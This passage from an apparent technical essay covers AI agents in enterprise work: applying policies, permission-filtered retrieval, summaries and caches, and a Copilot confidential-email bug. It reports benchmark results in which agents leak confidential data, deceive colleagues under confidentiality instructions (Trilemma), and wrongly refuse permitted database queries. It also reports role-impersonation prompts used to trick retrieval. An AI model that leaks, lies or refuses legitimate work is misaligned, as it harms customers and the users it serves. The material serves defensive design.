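Agents can also match correct information to the wrong item. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026), a model failed to flag that a new loan lacked covenants, which are promises a borrower makes to the lender. The application listed covenants from an earlier loan, and the model couldn't tell which loan they belonged to. In *Bank-World* (2026), agents calculated the correct total payment but divided it wrongly among the recipients.

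### Would a long context be enough?

Shi and colleagues also put the bank's entire document collection into the prompt. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did best, but their pass^1 was only about 12 per cent. GPT-5.2 scored more than twice as high when it searched the collection instead. Newer models read inputs of this length far better, and the whole collection would fill only a fifth of a one-million-token context window, so the experiment is worth repeating with them.

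A test should compare how one current model performs when it has the whole document collection, when it can search the collection, and when it has only the documents it needs. If the model did as well with the whole collection as with only the needed documents, that would show it can find the governing policy by itself. Both scores would also have to be high to show that it applies the policy correctly. If both were 40 per cent, the extra documents would do no harm, but the agent would still often misapply the right ones.

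The test should include pairs of requests that differ only in the customer's region or class, requests that almost qualify for an exception, and approved cases followed immediately by similar forbidden ones. A high pass^4 on these would be strong evidence that having the policies in a long context is enough for an agent to choose the right one.

In some cases, the experimenters should remove a required policy without telling the model. Even a model with a long context can't read a document that nobody loaded, so it should stop and ask for it. If the model did this as reliably as software that checks a list of required sources, a shop could do without the list.

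## Where must access permissions be enforced?

A harness can omit a required policy, but it can also load too much information. Suppose a customer named Harris asks the refund agent why a refund is late, and the search returns the case file of a different Harris. The model can then use the other customer's address in a reply, a tool call, a memory note or the next summary. A larger context window can hold more such files, but it doesn't determine who may read them.

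Search software doesn't settle it either, because it ranks passages by relevance. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, put documents from three departments into one system and had users from one department search for another's material. Without a permission filter, 98 to 100 per cent of these searches returned at least one passage the user had no right to see. Safe retrieval returns only

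$$\{d \in D : \text{relevance}(q,d) > \theta \;\wedge\; P(u,d) = \text{permit}\}$$

where $D$ is the collection, $q$ the question, $\theta$ the cut-off for relevance and $P(u,d)$ the rule on whether user $u$ may read passage $d$. Larger windows and better search help with the relevance condition and do nothing for the permission.

The alternative is to let the model read everything and train it to withhold what the user shouldn't know. People manage this, as when a shop assistant knows hundreds of customers' addresses without revealing them to other customers.

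### Can models withhold what they have read?

In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) gave agents a simulated company's sales and service records, then asked them for other customers' phone numbers, internal sales figures and unpublished pricing. The agents should have refused, but with ordinary instructions none of the nine models did so more than 3 per cent of the time. The researchers then added explicit guidelines on confidential data. The table shows results for four of the models on single questions.

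| Model | Refusals, ordinary instructions | Refusals, with guidelines | Ordinary tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 62.9% | 8.5% / 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1% | 37.5% | 18.1% / 17.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4% | 24.2% | 38.8% / 33.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0% | 1.7% | 20.6% / 22.5% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that models do less useful work when they keep information confidential. But on single questions, only two of the nine models lost more than one point. The larger problem is that even the best model answered more than a third of the forbidden questions, and its refusal rate fell to 47.9 per cent in longer conversations.

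Later tests are harder to compare because the secret is part of the material for a legitimate task. In *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to write to a colleague or an outsider using material that contained four facts the recipient needed and four the recipient shouldn't get, such as the lowest price a negotiator would accept. GPT-5 revealed at least one sensitive fact in 27.8 per cent of cases and passed on 93.0 per cent of the needed facts. DeepSeek-R1 leaked least often, in 15.8 per cent of cases, but left out nearly half of what the recipient needed. Models that conveyed more of the needed facts tended to leak more, though the correlation was modest (about 0.4), and GPT-4.1 did slightly better than GPT-5 on both measures.

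Current models still leak sensitive data. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 41 business tasks in October. In 249 of 2,304 answered runs, or about 11 per cent, the agent tried to send sensitive data, such as a confidential score for how likely a customer was to leave, to the wrong audience. The rate is probably higher in the tasks that contained such data. Even the four best models, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each committed some violation in 22 to 24 per cent of their runs, counting false claims and other errors as well as leaks.

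Instructions to keep a secret can also make an agent lie. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents learned from private messages that a colleague didn't want to work with Bob. Their instructions ruled out disclosing personal information, but 41 of 135 agents disclosed the preference, usually to explain why they couldn't take a task. In a comparison of seven open models, confidentiality instructions protected the preference better, but the share of agents that deceived nobody fell from 38 per cent to about 20 per cent.

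Training helps some models respect access limits. In a small test in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026), models wrote database queries for users who could see only certain rows. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the limits in 2.8 per cent of cases and wrongly refused 9.9 per cent, while DeepSeek-Coder broke them in 50.3 per cent and wrongly refused 0.9 per cent. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) found the same trade-off between violations and wrong refusals in models trained or instructed to respect roles, and recommends combining learned restraint with structural checks.

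Removing secrets from the finished answer is no substitute for enforcing permissions earlier. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting retrieval systems, reports a test of a filter that deleted any run of eight words or word pieces matching a protected document. The filter stopped all long verbatim copying, but an attacker who could ask three questions still recovered 48.3 per cent of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B, because a model can reword a fact.

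The best argument for training a model to control permissions internally is that a filter does not affect how the model uses text it is allowed to read. *Permit* (2026) makes this argument, but presents its method as compatible with ordinary access rules, not as a replacement for them.

### Permissioned retrieval step by step

*Privacy Conductor* (2026) contends that a language model can't be trusted to decide who ought to receive a document. It puts a fixed rule in the retrieval path, written by someone accountable for the policy, and the rule takes no account of how the request is worded. For the refund agent, the whole procedure could run as follows:

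1. **Labelling:** when the shop adds a document, the software splits it into passages and copies the document's permissions to each one. The passages in a case file carry the customer's account number.
2. **Identity:** Harris logs in, and the harness takes the account number from the login. Typing "I'm the manager" in the chat changes nothing.
3. **Current rights:** the software looks up what this account may read now.
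4. **Filtered search:** it searches only the passages whose labels match those rights.
5. **Final check:** just before the model call, it tests every passage again, including passages left over from earlier in the conversation.
6. **Logging:** it records who asked, which passages and versions reached the model, and which rule admitted them.

The shop can use the log to find out afterwards whose data reached which conversation. Sulpovar and colleagues' software keeps such a log of every document an agent reads, including the exact version.

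Arceo and Narsing also tried 90 prompts designed to trick the system, for example by impersonating someone with another role. Searches returned another department's data for 62 to 80 per cent of these prompts without the permission filter, and for none with it. The filter added about 19 milliseconds, mostly to confirm the user's identity, while the model took three to seven seconds to answer. The two developers tested their own software on 300 artificial documents, and a large company's more complex permissions could take longer to evaluate.

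Databases need finer checks than documents. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) separates access to a person or company, to a business area, and to individual fields. It also points out that the software must check permissions before it offers a choice of matches. If the agent asks "Do you mean J. Harris of Mill Lane or J. Harris of Park Street?", it has already disclosed an address.

A language model is a poor filter for access permissions. *ARBITER* (2025) used one to enforce roles and reached 85 per cent accuracy with an F1 score of 0.89. According to Liu and colleagues, a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94 on the same task.

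### Filtering before or after the search

Many systems search first and remove forbidden passages afterwards. This is easy to add to existing search software, but it can leave the model with little to work from. Suppose Harris's question brings up these passages, and the software keeps the top ten:

| Rank | Passage | May Harris read it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 10 | Other customers' late refunds | No |
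| 2 | General refund terms | Yes |
| 5 | How to pack a return | Yes |
| 9 | Shop opening hours | Yes |
| 12 | The bank's rejection of Harris's refund | Yes |
| 14 | Harris's new account details | Yes |

The filter deletes seven of the top ten passages, and none of the remaining three explains the delay. The two passages that do explain it rank 12th and 14th, so the software has already excluded them. If the software filters before selecting the top ten, forbidden passages take up no places, and these two move up to fourth and fifth.

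Fetching more results helps only up to a point. If a user may read a share $p$ of the collection, and permission has nothing to do with relevance, the software has to fetch about

$$m = \frac{k}{p}$$

passages to end up with $k$ permitted ones. With $p = 0.3$, ten permitted passages take about 33. If Harris may read 200 passages out of 50,000, they take 2,500.

Arceo and Narsing measured this loss with software that fetched five times as many passages as it needed. Recall, the share of the right passages that it returned, fell from 1.000 in a collection of 100 passages to 0.100 in one of 1,000 and 0.002 in one of 50,000. The late filter still blocked every forbidden passage, so the results would have been safe but, in the larger collections, nearly useless. But a late filter lost nothing in a simulation in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026), because it kept 20 results and at most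 eight facts about other people could compete for those places. Late filtering can therefore work when few forbidden passages compete with the permitted ones.

Filtering after the search is also less safe if something breaks. Liu and colleagues cite a test in which searching before filtering exposed forbidden passages in 86.1 per cent of queries. This presumably counts passages that entered the pipeline before the filter removed them, not ones a user saw, but a single fault in the filter would pass them on. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated such faults, and two of 1,000 queries leaked. None did when the database applied the access rule to each row. The 0.2 per cent depends on which faults were simulated, so it isn't an estimate of how often real filters fail.

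A company can also keep a separate index for each group of readers, so that a search never touches forbidden material. This takes more storage, because a passage that six roles may read has to be stored in six indexes, as *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) explains. The design in that paper uses separate partitions for users with narrow access and one filtered index for users with broad access. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) combines all three methods in its example of an insurer: a filter during the search, another after it, and a separate store for the most sensitive files.

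### Old labels and shared accounts

Copied permissions go out of date. If the shop moves an employee off the fraud team at ten in the morning and refreshes its index at midnight, the employee can search fraud files for another 14 hours. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that a policy change may require new labels on every passage. The shop can avoid most of this by labelling passages with "fraud team" instead of employees' names and looking up the team's members at each request. If a document's permissions change, the software still has to update the labels or check the permissions in the original system.

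Deleting a document may not remove it from the index. Liu and colleagues describe research on indexes that only mark entries as deleted. The lists of numbers that represent the text stay in the index until someone rebuilds it, and an attacker who obtains them can sometimes reconstruct part of the text.

Agents often log in to other systems with an account of their own. The refund agent's account can read every order, because it serves every customer. If Harris asks about order 4419, which belongs to someone else, the order system receives a request from an authorized account and answers it. The permission check on documents never comes into play. The harness should send Harris's identity along with the agent's, and the order system should return only what both may read:

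$$\text{readable} = R_{\text{agent}} \cap R_{\text{user}}$$

This rule causes trouble when the agent needs a fact that the customer mustn't learn. In a transcript from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a refund agent reads that the customer's risk level is "critical" and that the customer is on a watchlist. Its policy is to refuse the refund without mentioning either. If the harness hid everything the customer can't read, the agent might issue the refund. It is safer for ordinary code to read the flags and return only "send to specialized review", so that the model never sees the flags and can't leak them.

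### Summaries, caches and memories

A summary can reveal information from its sources to people who aren't allowed to read them. Suppose the shop's supervisor and accountant may read both a supplier contract and an insurance report, while the warehouse manager may read only the contract and the lawyer only the report. The agent summarizes both documents: "The supplier credits 40 dollars for each damaged machine, and the insurer suspects theft in the warehouse."

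If access to either document were enough, the warehouse manager would learn of the suspicion and the lawyer would learn the supplier's terms. Only people who may read both documents can safely read the summary:

$$\{\text{supervisor, accountant, manager}\} \cap \{\text{supervisor, accountant, lawyer}\} = \{\text{supervisor, accountant}\}$$

The rule can be too strict, because a summary may use only harmless parts of a restricted document. But software can't easily verify this, and a model told to judge it could make the same mistakes as a model told to keep a secret. Liu's design therefore lets a person release a particular summary to a particular audience. That release doesn't extend to anything the agent later derives from the summary. If someone revokes access to a source, the agent also stops using the summaries made from it.

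As an agent merges more sources, fewer people are allowed to read the result. If a shop's agent handles a hundred refund cases in one session, its compacted history contains a hundred customers' details, and no customer is allowed to read all of them. The shop should start a new context for each customer, even if the context window has room for the whole day's cases. If an agent needs long-term notes, it can keep separate notes for each audience.

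Cached answers also need the same access permissions as their sources. If the software stores its answer to the supervisor's question "Which refunds are late?" and reuses it for anyone who asks the same thing, it bypasses every check on the documents.

Liu tested these rules on 10,000 artificial histories in which an assistant talked with several people, separately and in groups. Without permission checks, 82 per cent of the contexts included something that a person in the conversation wasn't entitled to know, compared with none of 200,000 contexts with the checks. The design guarantees that zero if the software identifies everyone correctly, so the effect on retrieving useful memories is more informative. The share of relevant, permitted facts among the top five results rose from 67 to 97 per cent, because facts about other people no longer took up those places.

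### Copilot and the confidential emails

Microsoft confirmed a failure of this kind in February 2026. Companies can label an email "Confidential" and set a data loss prevention rule that keeps such emails away from Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's workplace assistant. From 21 January, Copilot Chat summarized labelled emails despite such rules. Microsoft told administrators that the emails were "being incorrectly processed", in a notice quoted by Willing (2026) in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security*. A code error affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders caused the failure, according to Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards*.

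Microsoft denies the suggestion in some headlines that Copilot showed people each other's secrets. In a statement published by WFMD, it said the user had written the emails and stored them in their own folders. Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) reports Microsoft's assurance that nobody saw anything they weren't already authorized to see, but objects that this misses the purpose of the confidentiality labels. Both points are fair, because Copilot processed emails it should have been blocked from processing but apparently didn't reveal them to anyone who lacked permission to read them. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* presumes that the exposed text included incoming messages in the same threads, so it may not have been limited to what the user wrote.

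An administrator at an affected organization described a test in an account reposted as Telkom University's *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information*. The administrator sent a labelled email about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. With the rule working, Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. That reply is harmless if the email's author sees it, but it would confirm to a colleague that the project exists. A Microsoft notice describes a vaguer message, from which users learn only that a company policy restricted some content.

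The fault lasted about four weeks and was in ordinary code outside the model, which shows that such code can fail too. A company could catch a similar fault much sooner by putting a labelled test email in every folder and having software ask the assistant about it each day.

### Permissions that were already too broad

A filter can enforce only the permissions it receives. Suppose the coffee machine shop keeps its payroll in a folder that all staff can open, and nobody has noticed. If an employee asks the agent what people in the warehouse earn, the filter allows the answer because the employee has permission to open the file. Before the shop had an agent, someone had to come across the file to see the salaries. The shop should therefore review its widely shared folders before it connects an agent to them. Wrong labels cause a similar problem. Liu and colleagues cite a defense that became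 vulnerable when 5 to 10 per cent of the labels were wrong.

The requester may also be allowed to see material that the recipient is not. This happened in *CI-Work*, so a filter based on the requester's permissions alone wouldn't have stopped those leaks. The harness could draft each outgoing message in a separate context that holds only what the recipient may read. This would sometimes withhold a fact the recipient needs but has no formal access to, and the sender would then have to release it.

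*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that passages that are harmless on their own can reveal a secret together. If one document shows that a warehouse has no shifts after March and another shows that its lease ends in April, the agent can infer that the warehouse will close. Any employee could infer this too, but an agent that reads hundreds of documents for each question is more likely to.

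Permission to read a document also has no bearing on whether it is true or still in force.
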